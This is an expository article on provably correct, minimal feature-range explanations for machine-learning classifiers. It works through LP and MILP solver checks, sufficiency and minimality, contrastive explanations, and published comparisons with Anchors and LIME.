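# Provably correct and minimal feature-range explanations for classifiers, and what they cost to compute

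## Classifiers, rules and solvers

A feature-range explanation is a rule that accounts for one decision of a trained classifier. It gives ranges of values for a few of the classifier's input measurements, and together these ranges are enough to determine the decision. *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization* (Rocha Filho, Rocha Neto and Rocha, 2026) gives such a rule for a classifier that predicts diabetes. The patient is 41 and has had seven pregnancies. Her glucose reading is 194, her blood pressure 68, her skin-fold thickness 28, her recorded insulin 0, her body mass index (BMI) 35.90 and her score for family history of diabetes 0.745. The classifier predicts "positive", and the rule is that if glucose is between 188.96 and 199 and BMI is between 35.66 and 67.10, the prediction is positive.

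The rule uses only two of the eight measurements, glucose and BMI. When both fall in the stated ranges, the classifier answers "positive" whatever the patient's age, number of pregnancies, blood pressure and other measurements, as long as these lie in their permitted intervals. A solver has proved this from the classifier's own formulas, so it holds for every such combination of values, including combinations that occur in no patient's record. Both conditions are necessary, because if either were dropped, some input that meets the other would come out negative. Neither range can grow by more than a small safety margin while the other stays fixed, because the upper ends, 199 for glucose and 67.10 for BMI, are already the largest values in the data, and lowering either lower end further would let in an input that the classifier labels negative. The proof covers only the classifier's behavior,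 and the classifier may still be wrong about the patient.

The best-known explanation tools (LIME, SHAP and Anchors) work from samples of a classifier's outputs and offer no proof of this kind. Formal explanations date from 2018 and 2019, and Marques-Silva (2022), in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning*, traces them to two independent teams. Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018), in *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, looked for a minimal set of features whose values, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to the decision. They first compiled the classifier into a decision diagram, which can grow exponentially with the number of features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2018), in *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, avoided this compilation by encoding a neural network as a set of constraints and using a general-purpose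 solver to find explanations.

Both teams fixed features at single values. For the diabetes patient, the explanation would be "glucose exactly 194 and BMI exactly 35.90, therefore positive", which is correct but applies to almost no other patient. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) defined explanations that use ranges instead. They argued that a height between 1.75 m and 1.84 m is more informative to a reader than a height of 1.825 m.

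### What a classifier computes

A feature is a quantity that a classifier takes as input, and its domain is the interval of values it may take. The instance is the input whose classification needs explaining. A class is a label that the classifier can assign, such as "positive" or "negative". The classifier is a function that assigns exactly one class to every point whose coordinates all lie in their domains. The domains of eight features form an eight-dimensional box, and a range rule marks out a smaller box inside it where the class never changes. Rocha Filho and colleagues rescale every feature to run from 0 to 1 before training, so a glucose reading of 194, on a scale that ends at 199, becomes about 0.975. They convert the finished rule back to the original units.

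A linear support vector machine (SVM) is about the simplest classifier to reason about. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias:

score = w·x + b = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wn·xn + b

The class is + if the score is at least 0 and − otherwise. The points with a score of exactly 0 form a flat boundary, which is a line for two features, a plane for three and a "hyperplane" for more. Training sets the weights w and the bias b so that the boundary leaves a wide gap between the two classes in the training data. A proof about the trained classifier needs only w, b and the domains, not the training data.

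The running example is a linear SVM with three features, f1, f2 and f3, each with the domain [0, 1]. Its score is

2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1

so the weights are 2, 1 and −1 and the bias is −1. The instance is (0.9, 0.8, 0.2). Its score is 1.8 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 1 = 1.4, and its class is therefore +.

A neural network is built from many such scores. It consists of layers, and each layer consists of units called neurons. Every neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a bias, just as an SVM does with the features, and then applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU network that function is the rectified linear unit, max(0, y), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one by 0. If x stands for the list of values leaving one layer, W for the table of weights leading to the next and b for that layer's biases, the next layer computes

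y = W·x + b, and then x′ = max(0, y), neuron by neuron

and x′ goes on to the layer after it. The first x is the input itself.

Ignatiev and colleagues give an example of a layer with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two neurons, whose sums are 2·x1 − x2 − 1 and x1 + x2 + 1. For the input (0.5, 0.8), the sums are −0.8 and 2.3. The ReLU changes the negative sum to 0 and leaves the positive one unchanged, so the layer's output is (0, 2.3).

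The last layer has one neuron for each class and no ReLU, and the network predicts the class with the largest output. Many networks then apply a softmax, which converts the outputs into positive numbers that add up to 1. The softmax does not change which output is largest, so a proof about the predicted class can leave it out.

A ReLU network is harder to reason about than an SVM because its neurons switch on and off. In the layer above, the first neuron is off and the second is on at (0.5, 0.8), and the outputs are linear functions of the inputs as long as neither neuron switches. When 2·x1 − x2 rises above 1, the first neuron switches on and the outputs follow a different linear formula. The networks that Rocha Filho and colleagues trained have one hidden layer (a layer between the input and the output) with as many neurons as there are features. For the diabetes data, that means eight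 neurons and up to 2⁸ = 256 on/off patterns, each with its own formula.

### Linear and mixed-integer programs

A linear program (LP) is the problem of making a linear function as small or as large as possible while the variables satisfy linear constraints, that is, equations or inequalities between weighted sums and constants. Here is one with two variables:

minimise x, subject to 2x + y ≥ 1.5, 0 ≤ x ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ 0.8

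A small x requires a large y, so we set y to its upper limit of 0.8. This leaves 2x ≥ 0.7, so the minimum is x = 0.35. When plotted, the constraints form a polygon, and the solution is at one of its corners. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for LPs, finds the solution in any number of dimensions by moving from corner to corner.

Some algorithms solve every LP in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method takes exponential time in the worst case, but Marques-Silva (2024) points out in *Logic-Based Explainability* that this hardly ever happens in practice.

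A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some of the variables must be whole numbers. If y must be whole in the same example, its only possible value between 0 and 0.8 is 0, so 2x must be at least 1.5 and the minimum rises from 0.35 to 0.75. Rounding the LP's solution would not give this answer, because rounding y up to 1 breaks its upper limit, and rounding it down to 0 while keeping x = 0.35 breaks the first constraint.

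MILP solvers therefore split the problem into cases according to the values of the whole-number variables. They solve an LP for each case and discard the case if its LP shows that it cannot improve on the best solution found so far. With k variables that can each be 0 or 1, there may be as many as 2ᵏ cases. Good solvers usually need to examine far fewer, but MILP is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every MILP in polynomial time. A variable that must be 0 or 1 can express a choice between two alternatives, such as a neuron being off or on, which linear constraints over real variables alone cannot. This is why proofs about linear SVMs need only LPs, while exact proofs about ReLU networks need MILPs.

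### When the constraints have no solution

Logicians call a set of constraints unsatisfiable if no values of the variables satisfy them all, and optimisation solvers report such a set as infeasible. For example, the LP above becomes infeasible if we add the constraint x ≤ 0.3. Then 2x is at most 0.6 and y is at most 0.8, so 2x + y is at most 1.4, which is less than the required 1.5. This proves that no solution exists. By Farkas's lemma, every infeasible LP has a proof of the same form, in which multiplying the constraints by suitable numbers and adding them gives a false inequality such as 1.4 ≥ 1.5.

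A proof that a MILP has no solution goes case by case. Suppose y must again be a whole number and x can now be at most 0.7. If y is 0, then x must be at least 0.75, which is above its limit. If y is 1 or more, it exceeds its own limit of 0.8. Both cases break a limit, so the MILP has no solution. The corresponding LP, which allows fractional y, has many solutions, such as x = 0.7 and y = 0.8.

An infeasible result from a solver rules out all values, even when the variables are real numbers and have infinitely many possible values. Trying a million random values and finding none that fit doesn't do this, because the next one might fit. Marques-Silva notes that solvers for MILP and related problems are exact if they have enough time. A solver that reaches its time limit first has not shown whether a solution exists.

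To test a range rule, one gives the solver constraints that describe a counterexample, meaning an input in the domain that satisfies the rule but receives another class. If the solver finds that these constraints have no solution, the rule holds.

Thrun had already used the idea in 1994, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, on a network that modelled a robot arm with five joints, mounted on a table that the arm could hit. Thrun started from a single safe position, with an upper and a lower bound on each joint's angle, and widened the intervals in small steps, using linear programming to check after each step that they contained no unsafe positions. In one case eight of the ten bounds were removed, leaving the rule that a position is safe if the second joint's angle is at most 90.5 degrees and the third's is at most 27.3 degrees. The rule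 covered 17.1% of all the positions in the model by volume.

Thrun's method applied linear programming to each layer of the network separately. This made the intervals wider than necessary, so the method could fail to confirm a correct rule. A MILP that contains all the layers of a ReLU network avoids this problem but needs one binary variable for each ReLU neuron.

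## What correctness guarantees and where it stops

A range rule is correct if it is sufficient, which means that every input in the domain that satisfies the rule receives the same class as the instance. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, gives the formal condition for rules that fix features at single values. With ranges in place of single values, it becomes:

for every x in the domain: if lᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ uᵢ for each feature i in the rule, then κ(x) = κ(v)

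Here v is the instance, κ(x) is the class the classifier assigns to x, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the ends of feature i's range. The instance always satisfies its own rule, so a rule cannot count as correct merely because no input satisfies it.

A solver tests this statement by searching for a counterexample. An "if … then" statement fails for a particular x only when the first part is true and the second part is false. The whole statement therefore fails exactly when some x meets four conditions together:

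1. x satisfies the rule.
2. Every feature of x lies in its domain.
3. The model's formulas assign x a class k.
4. k is different from the instance's class.

If we write these conditions as constraints, their solutions are the counterexamples, so the rule is sufficient exactly when none exist. A solver that finishes therefore either proves that the rule is sufficient or returns a counterexample.

Take the running example, whose score is 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1, and the rule "f1 is at least 0.8 and f2 is at least 0.5, therefore +". The constraints for a counterexample are

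0.8 ≤ f1 ≤ 1, 0.5 ≤ f2 ≤ 1, 0 ≤ f3 ≤ 1 and 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 < 0

Within the ranges, 2·f1 is at least 1.6, f2 is at least 0.5 and −f3 is at least −1. The score is then at least 1.6 + 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.1, which contradicts the last constraint, so the rule is sufficient. If we lower the limit on f1 to 0.7, the constraints have a solution. The input (0.7, 0.5, 1) satisfies the new rule, but its score is −0.1 and its class is −.

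### Rules that hold for most inputs

Anchors also returns rules with ranges. Rocha Filho and colleagues give an example from the Iris dataset, which has measurements of three iris species: if the sepal width is at most 3.0 and the petal length is more than 1.5, the prediction is versicolor. Anchors tests a candidate rule by running the classifier on random inputs that satisfy it. From the results it estimates the rule's precision, which is the share of such inputs that get the same class as the instance being explained, and it accepts the rule if the estimate is high enough. This works for any classifier, even one whose formulas are secret.

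A high precision estimate from Anchors does not rule out counterexamples. If a rule fails for one in 10,000 of the inputs that Anchors draws from, a sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing no failure. Inputs that the sampling never produces do not affect the estimate, however many of them break the rule.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, found a counterexample of this kind in a small dataset of animals. Their classifier was a set of boosted trees built with XGBoost, with one tree for each of seven classes. Each tree tested a single yes/no condition on the input and output a score for its class, and the classifier chose the class with the highest score. Anchors explained why the classifier labelled a pit viper a reptile with four conditions: it has no hair, gives no milk, has no teeth (according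 to the dataset) and has no fins. A toad in the same dataset meets all four conditions, but the classifier labels it an amphibian.

The solver's rule for the pit viper has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. We can check the rule by hand, because these conditions fix the scores of the six other classes. The highest of those scores is −0.0537, for mammals. The reptile score then depends only on whether the animal is venomous, and is 0.0290 if it is and −0.0445 if it isn't. Both are above −0.0537, so the classifier predicts "reptile" either way. The toad falls outside the rule because it has no tail, which raises its amphibian score to 0.0079.

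The team then measured how often such failures occur. They used five datasets with 9 to 21 features each, two on reoffending and the others on income, loans and credit risk. They trained an XGBoost model on a random 80% of each dataset, with 50 trees per class, each up to three questions deep. They explained the prediction for every distinct instance with Anchors and with LIME, and used the solver Z3 to search for a counterexample to each explanation. LIME ranks features instead of giving a rule, so they set it to return as many features as were in a subset-minimal explanation they had already computed.

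| Dataset | Instances | Anchors rules with a counterexample | LIME explanations with a counterexample | Average features in an Anchors rule | Average features after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5,579 | 80.5% | 61.3% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending (loans) | 4,414 | 3.0% | 24.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 94.1% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| Compas (reoffending) | 778 | 84.4% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
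| German (credit risk) | 1,000 | 99.7% | 85.3% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Most of the Anchors rules were too short. On the German credit data they used 2.2 features on average, while the corrected rules needed 9.0. On the lending data, where one or two features usually determine the prediction, 97% of the Anchors rules were both sufficient and free of unnecessary features. Some explanations were sufficient but included a feature they did not need, including 20.6% of LIME's explanations on the Compas data but at most 1.7% of the Anchors rules on any dataset.

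The table shows the percentage of rules with at least one counterexample anywhere in the domain. A rule that holds for 99.9% of inputs counts as a failure, just like one that holds for half. Anchors is designed for high precision rather than perfect precision, so its rules may still describe the classifier's usual behavior well. They are less useful to someone who needs to know that a rule holds in one particular case. The toad counterexample was in the data, but some of the others may be inputs that could never occur in practice.

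### Wrong models and impossible inputs

A sufficient rule can describe a classifier correctly even when the classifier's prediction is wrong. Chagas, Viana and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable XAI Explanations in Sudden Cardiac Death Prediction for Chagas Cardiomyopathy*, trained an XGBoost model on 120 patients with a heart disease caused by a parasite, 19 of whom had died suddenly. They report that their solver-based explanations were 100% faithful to the model, as the method guarantees. In cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on patients left out of its training, the model identified 95% of the sudden deaths on average. Its precision was 81%, so about one in five of its warnings was false, and the explanations of those false warnings were as faithful to the model as the explanations of the true ones.

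The guarantee also covers inputs that cannot exist, because the domain contains every combination of feature values. For the diabetes classifier, that includes a patient with the lowest age in the data and the highest number of pregnancies. If such a patient breaks a rule, the solver rejects it, so the final rule has more conditions or narrower ranges than real patients require.

The remedy is to tell the solver which inputs are possible. Cooper and Amgoud (2023), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, study a definition that does this. If C(x) means that x satisfies all the known constraints on the inputs, a rule is sufficient when

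for every x in the domain: if C(x) holds and x satisfies the rule, then κ(x) = κ(v)

The solver adds C to the other constraints in its test. This can remove counterexamples but never create them, so every sufficient rule remains sufficient, and some shorter rules may become sufficient.

In one example, a classifier takes two features, sex and pregnancy, and outputs 1 if the person is female or pregnant. For a man who is not pregnant, it outputs 0. Without constraints, the explanation for that output must include both "male" and "not pregnant", because the solver would otherwise return a pregnant man as a counterexample. With the constraint that only women can be pregnant, "male" is enough.

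Constraints on numerical features work in the same way. Suppose that f3 can never exceed f2 in the running example, just as a patient's diastolic blood pressure cannot exceed the systolic pressure. Without the constraint, fixing only f1 at 0.9 is not sufficient, because the input (0.9, 0, 1) is a counterexample with a score of −0.2. The constraint rules out this input and keeps f2 − f3 from being negative, so the score is at least 2·0.9 − 1 = 0.8 and f1 alone is sufficient.

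However, constraints can also produce explanations that are correct but misleading. Cooper and Amgoud describe a classifier that reads only f1 and outputs 1 when f1 is 0. Suppose that f1 can be 1 only if f2 is also 1. Then f2 = 0 implies f1 = 0, so "f2 is 0" is a sufficient explanation for the output 1, although the classifier does not use f2. There can be very many such explanations. In another example, the classifier reads only the last of n features, and a constraint makes this feature 1 exactly when at least half of n (rounded down) of the others are 1. If all the features are 1, any group of exactly that many other features gives an explanation. With 21 features, there are 184,756 such groups, plus the one explanation that names the feature the classifier uses.

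Cooper and Amgoud propose discarding an explanation if another one covers all the same possible inputs and more. This leaves only "f1 is 0" in the first of these examples and only the last feature in the second. The comparison makes explanations considerably harder to compute. Cooper and Amgoud also study a version that needs less computation because it uses only a sample of the possible inputs, but its explanations for different inputs may no longer be consistent with one another.

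### Same class, different confidence

Two inputs can satisfy the same rule and get the same class even though the classification is almost certain for one and nearly a tie for the other. Many classifiers provide a measure of this certainty. A two-class boosted-tree model, for example, adds its trees' outputs to get a score S and predicts + if S is at least 0. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−S)) converts S into a confidence in + between 0 and 1. A score of 0 gives 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95.

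*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, June 2026) introduced explanations that guarantee a minimum confidence as well as the class. It defines an explanation's worst case as the score closest to 0 among all the inputs that satisfy the explanation. A solver finds the worst case by minimising the score for an instance of class +, or maximising it for an instance of class −, subject to the model's formulas and the explanation.

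One of their examples is a model with two trees that separates the species setosa (class −) from other irises. For one flower, a petal width of 1.9 is a sufficient explanation for "setosa". At this width the second tree always outputs −2, but the first outputs −3 or −1 depending on the petal's length. The total is therefore −5 or −3, which corresponds to 99.3% or 95.3% confidence in setosa, so the explanation guarantees only that the confidence is at least 95.3%.

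A user can then set a minimum score τ. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed at the instance's value and tries to free them one by one. It frees a feature only if the worst-case score stays at or above τ. Ordinary abductive explanations are the case τ = 0. τ cannot exceed the instance's own score, because the instance satisfies every explanation of itself.

The algorithm needs to consider each feature only once. Freeing a feature only adds possible inputs, so it can't improve the worst case. If freeing a feature breaks the threshold now, it would still do so after the algorithm had freed others.

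In the running example, a higher threshold means fixing more features. The instance scores 1.4. If we fix f1 at 0.9 and f2 at 0.8, the class is certain to be +, but the score falls to 0.6 when f3 is 1. Fixing f1 and f3 instead also gives a worst case of 0.6. To guarantee a score of at least 1, we have to fix all three features.

Chagas and colleagues tested the method on boosted trees and found that ordinary explanations often guaranteed much less confidence than the model had in the instance itself. Their own explanations consistently raised the guaranteed minimum and were only modestly longer. The guarantee covers only the model's own confidence, which can be high even when the prediction is wrong. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues had already developed a similar guarantee in 2023 for boosted trees that predict a number instead of a class. Their rules keep the prediction within a given interval.

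Range rules need such a threshold even more than rules with fixed values. An SVM's score changes continuously, so a range can grow until the worst-case score reaches 0 or the range reaches the end of the domain. A rule with maximal ranges therefore includes inputs with scores close to 0. Testing against τ instead of 0 would stop the ranges earlier. Alternatively, the classifier can return no prediction when the score is close to 0 (a reject option).

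### Strict inequalities and rounding

The proof that a rule is sufficient is only as reliable as the software that produces it, and the first difficulty arises at the boundary between the classes. In the running example, an input belongs to class − if its score is less than 0, but LP and MILP solvers accept only constraints with ≤, ≥ or =, not <. One reason is that a problem with a strict inequality may have no best solution. For example, there is no smallest number greater than 0.

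Two obvious substitutes for "score < 0" are "score ≤ 0" and "score ≤ −0.001". The first is safe because it includes every real counterexample, but it also includes inputs that score exactly 0 and belong to class +, so the solver may reject a sufficient rule. The second excludes those inputs but misses any counterexample that scores between −0.001 and 0, so the solver may accept a wrong rule. The problem does not arise when the instance belongs to class −, since counterexamples then score at least 0. For neural networks, Rocha Filho and colleagues count a tie between two outputs as a counterexample, which again requires only ≤.

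A similar problem affects the ends of the ranges. If the class changes when a feature reaches exactly 0.7 but not at any value below that, there is no largest safe value. Rocha Filho and colleagues therefore solve optimisation problems to find the nearest value at which the class can change, and end the range a small margin, ε, short of it. If this would exclude the instance's own value, they end the range at the instance's value instead.

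In the running example, suppose f2 stays at 0.8 and f3 can take any value. The class is certain to be + as long as f1 is at least 0.6. With an ε of 0.001, the range for f1 would start at 0.601. The rule is still sufficient, but it leaves out the safe values between 0.6 and 0.601, so the ranges are maximal only up to ε.

The margin also gives some protection against rounding. Most LP and MILP solvers round their calculations and accept a solution that violates a constraint by a tiny amount, often around one millionth. The classifier rounds too, so it may assign an input very close to the boundary to a different class than exact arithmetic would. At f1 = 0.601 the worst-case score is 0.002, far larger than these errors. But the protection depends on the feature's weight. If the weight were 0.0001 instead of 2, the same ε would change the score by only one ten-millionth, less than the solver's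 tolerance.

Z3, the solver that Ignatiev and colleagues used to check Anchors, handles strict inequalities directly. It also calculates with exact fractions, which prevents rounding errors in the solver but not in the classifier.

### Bugs in explainers

Programming errors are another risk. Marques-Silva argues that formal guarantees matter only if explainers can be checked for bugs. In 2025, Marques-Silva, Huang, Izza and Ignatiev examined PyXAI, a public library from a research group in Lens, France. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues describe it as a tool for explaining decision trees, random forests and boosted trees that works from the model itself and so ensures faithful explanations. The four researchers reported that some of its explanations were not sufficient and that many others contained unnecessary features. They also found errors in its contrastive explanations, which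 name a minimal set of features whose values would have to change for the class to change.

The PyXAI team responded in *About the paper “Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers”* and admitted one bug, which they have fixed. In a random forest, each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. PyXAI had applied the wrong rule to tied votes, which made some explanations incorrect. The team said these cases seemed infrequent and would probably be even rarer in forests with more trees.

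They rejected most of the other criticisms, saying the study had used a different definition of an explanation. The study's explanations are sets of features fixed at the instance's values, while PyXAI's are sets of conditions that appear in the trees, such as "age is over 5". The team illustrated the difference with a model that decides whether a patient can have a certain medicine. A patient can have it if they are over 5 and either are not over 30 or have not had a particular vaccine.

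For an unvaccinated patient aged 25, the study's definition allows only one explanation, "age is 25". PyXAI gives two, "over 5 and not over 30" and "over 5 and unvaccinated". By the study's standard, vaccination status is unnecessary in the second, since age alone is enough. But the second also covers unvaccinated patients aged 40 or 60, whom the first leaves out. The team added that PyXAI's explanations can expose mistakes in the model. A doctor who knows that children must not have the medicine would see from "over 5" that the model is wrong, but would have no reason to suspect a mistake from "age is 25".

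The team said the errors in the contrastive explanations disappear when PyXAI uses its "domain theory", which records how the conditions are related (for example, that anyone over 30 is also over 5). They said users should always include it.

The tie-break bug is an error under either definition, because it produced rules that did not guarantee the class. The dispute over unnecessary features is mainly about what an explanation should be, and PyXAI's answer is close to the idea of a range rule. The reply is less convincing on the domain theory, because if leaving the theory out can produce false explanations, the guarantee depends on the user setting up the tool correctly. The two sides develop competing methods, so both have a stake in the outcome.

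One way to prevent such bugs is to prove that the explainer is correct. In *Certified Logic-Based Explainable AI* (2023), Hurault and Marques-Silva did this with Coq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They proved that existing algorithms for explaining monotonic classifiers are correct, then extracted from the proofs a working program that computes the explanations. In *Certified Enumeration of AI Explanations* (2025), Contet, Defourné and Hurault turned to listing explanations for the same kind of classifier.

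A monotonic classifier's class never goes down when a feature goes up, so we can test a range rule without a solver. We set every feature to the lowest value that the rule and the domain allow, and then to the highest. If the class is the same both times, it is the same for every input in between. The test also works for a linear SVM if we reverse the features with negative weights. For the rule "f1 is at least 0.8 and f2 is at least 0.5", the two extreme inputs are (0.8, 0.5, 1) and (1, 1, 0). They score 0.1 and 2, so both belong to class +. ReLU networks are not monotonic in general, so this test does not work for them.

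One can also check each rule the explainer produces with one call to a separate solver, instead of proving the explainer itself correct. When Ignatiev and colleagues checked the Anchors rules this way, each rule took an average of 0.05 to 0.17 seconds on four of the datasets and 1.33 seconds on the German credit data. The check can be simpler for a linear SVM, because Farkas's lemma reduces the proof to a few multiplications and additions that anyone can repeat.

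## Minimality of the feature set

A rule that fixes every feature at the instance's value is always sufficient, because only the instance satisfies it, but it doesn't show which features mattered. A useful explanation leaves features out, and there are two standards of minimality. A sufficient set of features is subset-minimal if removing any one feature makes it insufficient. It is a smallest explanation if no sufficient set has fewer features.

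Every smallest explanation is subset-minimal, but a subset-minimal explanation need not be smallest. For example, a linear classifier might have the score 2·f1 + f2 + f3 − 1.5, with each feature ranging over [0, 1]. The instance (1, 1, 1) then scores 2.5. Fixing only f1 at 1 keeps the score at or above 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so {f1} is sufficient. Fixing both f2 and f3 at 1 gives the same lower bound, but fixing only one of them lets the score fall to −0.5. The set {f2, f3} is therefore subset-minimal, although it is twice as large as {f1}.

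### The deletion algorithm

The usual way to find a subset-minimal set is the deletion algorithm. It works like the search for explanations with a guaranteed confidence, except that the solver only has to check whether the class can change. The algorithm starts with every feature fixed and goes through them one at a time, freeing each feature unless the class could then change. With n features, this takes n solver calls. Ignatiev and colleagues used the algorithm to explain neural networks in 2018, but it is much older. Marques-Silva traces it to the computer scientist Leslie Valiant, and mentions a view that it is implicit in work from the nineteenth century.

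The result depends on the order. The running example has the score 2·f1 + f2 − f3 − 1 and the instance (0.9, 0.8, 0.2), and two different orders give these steps:

| Order | Feature tried | Features fixed during the test | Lowest possible score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f3, f2, f1 | f3 | f1, f2 | 0.6 | free |
| | f2 | f1 | −0.2 | keep |
| | f1 | f2 | −1.2 | keep |
| f1, f2, f3 | f1 | f2, f3 | −0.4 | keep |
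| | f2 | f1, f3 | 0.6 | free |
| | f3 | f1 | −0.2 | keep |

The first order leaves {f1, f2} and the second leaves {f1, f3}.

As with the confidence thresholds, one pass is enough to make the final set subset-minimal. The algorithm keeps feature i only if the solver finds a counterexample that agrees with the instance on every other feature still fixed at that point. Those features include the rest of the final set, so the same counterexample shows that the final set is no longer sufficient if i is removed, alone or with other features.

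An explainer has to test the features in sequence, because whether it can safely free one depends on which others it has already freed. In the running example, freeing f2 alone is safe, and so is freeing f3 alone, but freeing both lets the score fall to −0.2. As Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) point out in *FAME*, an explainer that tested each feature separately and then freed all those that passed could produce wrong rules.

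However, a single solver call can safely test a whole block of features. If the test fails, the algorithm splits the block in half and tries again. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 28 × 28 = 784 pixels each. For a network with two hidden layers of ten neurons, testing in blocks cut the average time per image from 183 to 65 seconds without changing the average size of the explanations.

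The proof of minimality also assumes that the solver completes every test. If it runs out of time on a feature, the algorithm must keep that feature, so the final set is sufficient but may contain unnecessary features. De Palma and colleagues encountered this problem with a network of about 230,000 ReLUs and a limit of 60 seconds per test. The explanations for three MNIST digits averaged 452 pixels, and the solver had not proved any of those pixels necessary. This task was easier than explaining a decision over the whole domain, because each free pixel could move only a limited distance from its original value.

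### Contrastive explanations and hitting sets

An abductive explanation shows why the classifier chose a class, and a contrastive explanation shows why it did not choose another. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features that can change the class when only those features vary. The running example has two contrastive explanations, {f1} and {f2, f3}. Varying f1 alone can lower the score to −0.4. Varying both f2 and f3 can lower it to −0.2, but varying only one of them cannot lower it below 0.6.

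*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) showed that the abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each kind determines the other. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. In the running example, a set that hits both {f1} and {f2, f3} must contain f1 and either f2 or f3. The minimal hitting sets are therefore {f1, f2} and {f1, f3}, the two sets that the deletion algorithm found.

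To see why this holds, suppose a set of fixed features shares no feature with some contrastive explanation. All the features in that explanation are then free, so the class can change and the fixed set is not sufficient. Conversely, if a fixed set is not sufficient, some counterexample differs from the instance only in free features. Those features include a contrastive explanation that shares no feature with the fixed set.

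Izza and colleagues found that replacing fixed values with ranges does not change either collection of feature sets. Widening one feature's range only admits more inputs, so a counterexample showing that another feature is necessary still satisfies the wider rule. An explainer can therefore choose the features first, with their values fixed, and widen those values into ranges afterwards.

The duality also gives a way to search for a smallest explanation. The algorithm that Ignatiev and colleagues used keeps a list of sets that every explanation must hit. In each round it finds a smallest hitting set for the list and asks the solver whether fixing those features is sufficient. If not, the solver returns a counterexample, and the algorithm adds to the list the set of features on which the counterexample differs from the instance. For the classifier with the score 2·f1 + f2 + f3 − 1.5, the search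 might go like this:

| Round | Features fixed | Counterexample | Set added to the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0, 0) | {f1, f2, f3} |
| 2 | f2 | (0, 1, 0) | {f1, f3} |
| 3 | f3 | (0, 0, 1) | {f1, f2} |
| 4 | f1 | none exists | |

The search ends with {f1}. No sufficient set can be smaller than the smallest hitting set, because every sufficient set must hit every set on the list.

The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the number of features, and finding a smallest hitting set is NP-hard. Even so, *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) describes this approach as often more efficient than computing a smallest explanation directly.

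If the search takes too long, small contrastive explanations can still limit how far a given explanation could be from the smallest size. In *Towards Formal XAI*, Bassan and Katz (2022) look for single features and pairs of features that can change the class. Every explanation must contain all the single features and at least one member of each remaining pair, which gives a lower limit on its size. In the running example, the single feature f1 and the pair {f2, f3} give a limit of two, so both two-feature explanations found above are as small as possible.

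Bassan and Katz tried this on networks with two hidden layers, of 30 and 10 neurons, using the 100 images on which each network was least confident. After an hour per image, the explanations for MNIST digits were on average at most 1.61 times as large as the smallest possible, and those for pictures of clothing were at most 1.19 times as large.

### What the first experiments found

Ignatiev and colleagues compared the two standards in their 2018 paper. They used twelve datasets with 9 to 32 features and trained networks with one hidden layer of 10, 15 or 20 neurons. Each method had 30 minutes on a laptop to explain every instance in a dataset. The table shows averages per instance for six of the datasets, obtained with a MILP solver.

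| Dataset | Features | Size, subset-minimal | Size, smallest | Seconds, subset-minimal | Seconds, smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass | 9 | 7.82 | 7.68 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Breast cancer | 9 | 5.15 | 4.86 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Cleve | 13 | 8.62 | 7.89 | 0.32 | 5.14 |
| Voting | 16 | 4.56 | 3.46 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Hepatitis | 19 | 11.42 | 9.39 | 0.06 | 2.89 |
| Backache | 32 | 19.28 | unfinished | 0.85 | unfinished |

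The search for smallest explanations finished on nine of the twelve datasets. On those nine, its explanations were 0.8 features shorter on average, and it took about 2 to 48 times as long. Ignatiev and colleagues concluded that the overall advantage of smallest explanations was questionable. Many explanations were long by either standard, and on most of the datasets at least one instance needed every feature.

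They also trained networks to tell two MNIST digits apart. A subset-minimal explanation took about 53 seconds and contained 64% of the pixels on average. The search for a smallest explanation never finished within an hour.

The length of an explanation depends on the classifier as well as on the method. Shih and colleagues used a Bayesian network classifier to classify a US House of Representatives voting record of 16 votes. The smallest explanations they computed for this record contained nine votes. Ignatiev and colleagues trained four neural networks on the same dataset, and the subset-minimal explanations they computed for the same record contained three to five votes.

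### Choosing the order

The deletion algorithm can find any subset-minimal set if it tries to delete the features outside that set first. So some order always leads to a smallest explanation, but nobody knows in advance which one.

A simple heuristic is to try freeing the features that seem least important first, since this is less likely to change the class. Bassan and Katz rank the features with LIME. A poor ranking can make the explanation longer or the search slower, but it can't make the explanation incorrect, because the solver still checks every step. On MNIST, *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that going through the pixels in sequence gave larger explanations than ranking them by sensitivity or by Shapley values (the measure of importance behind SHAP).

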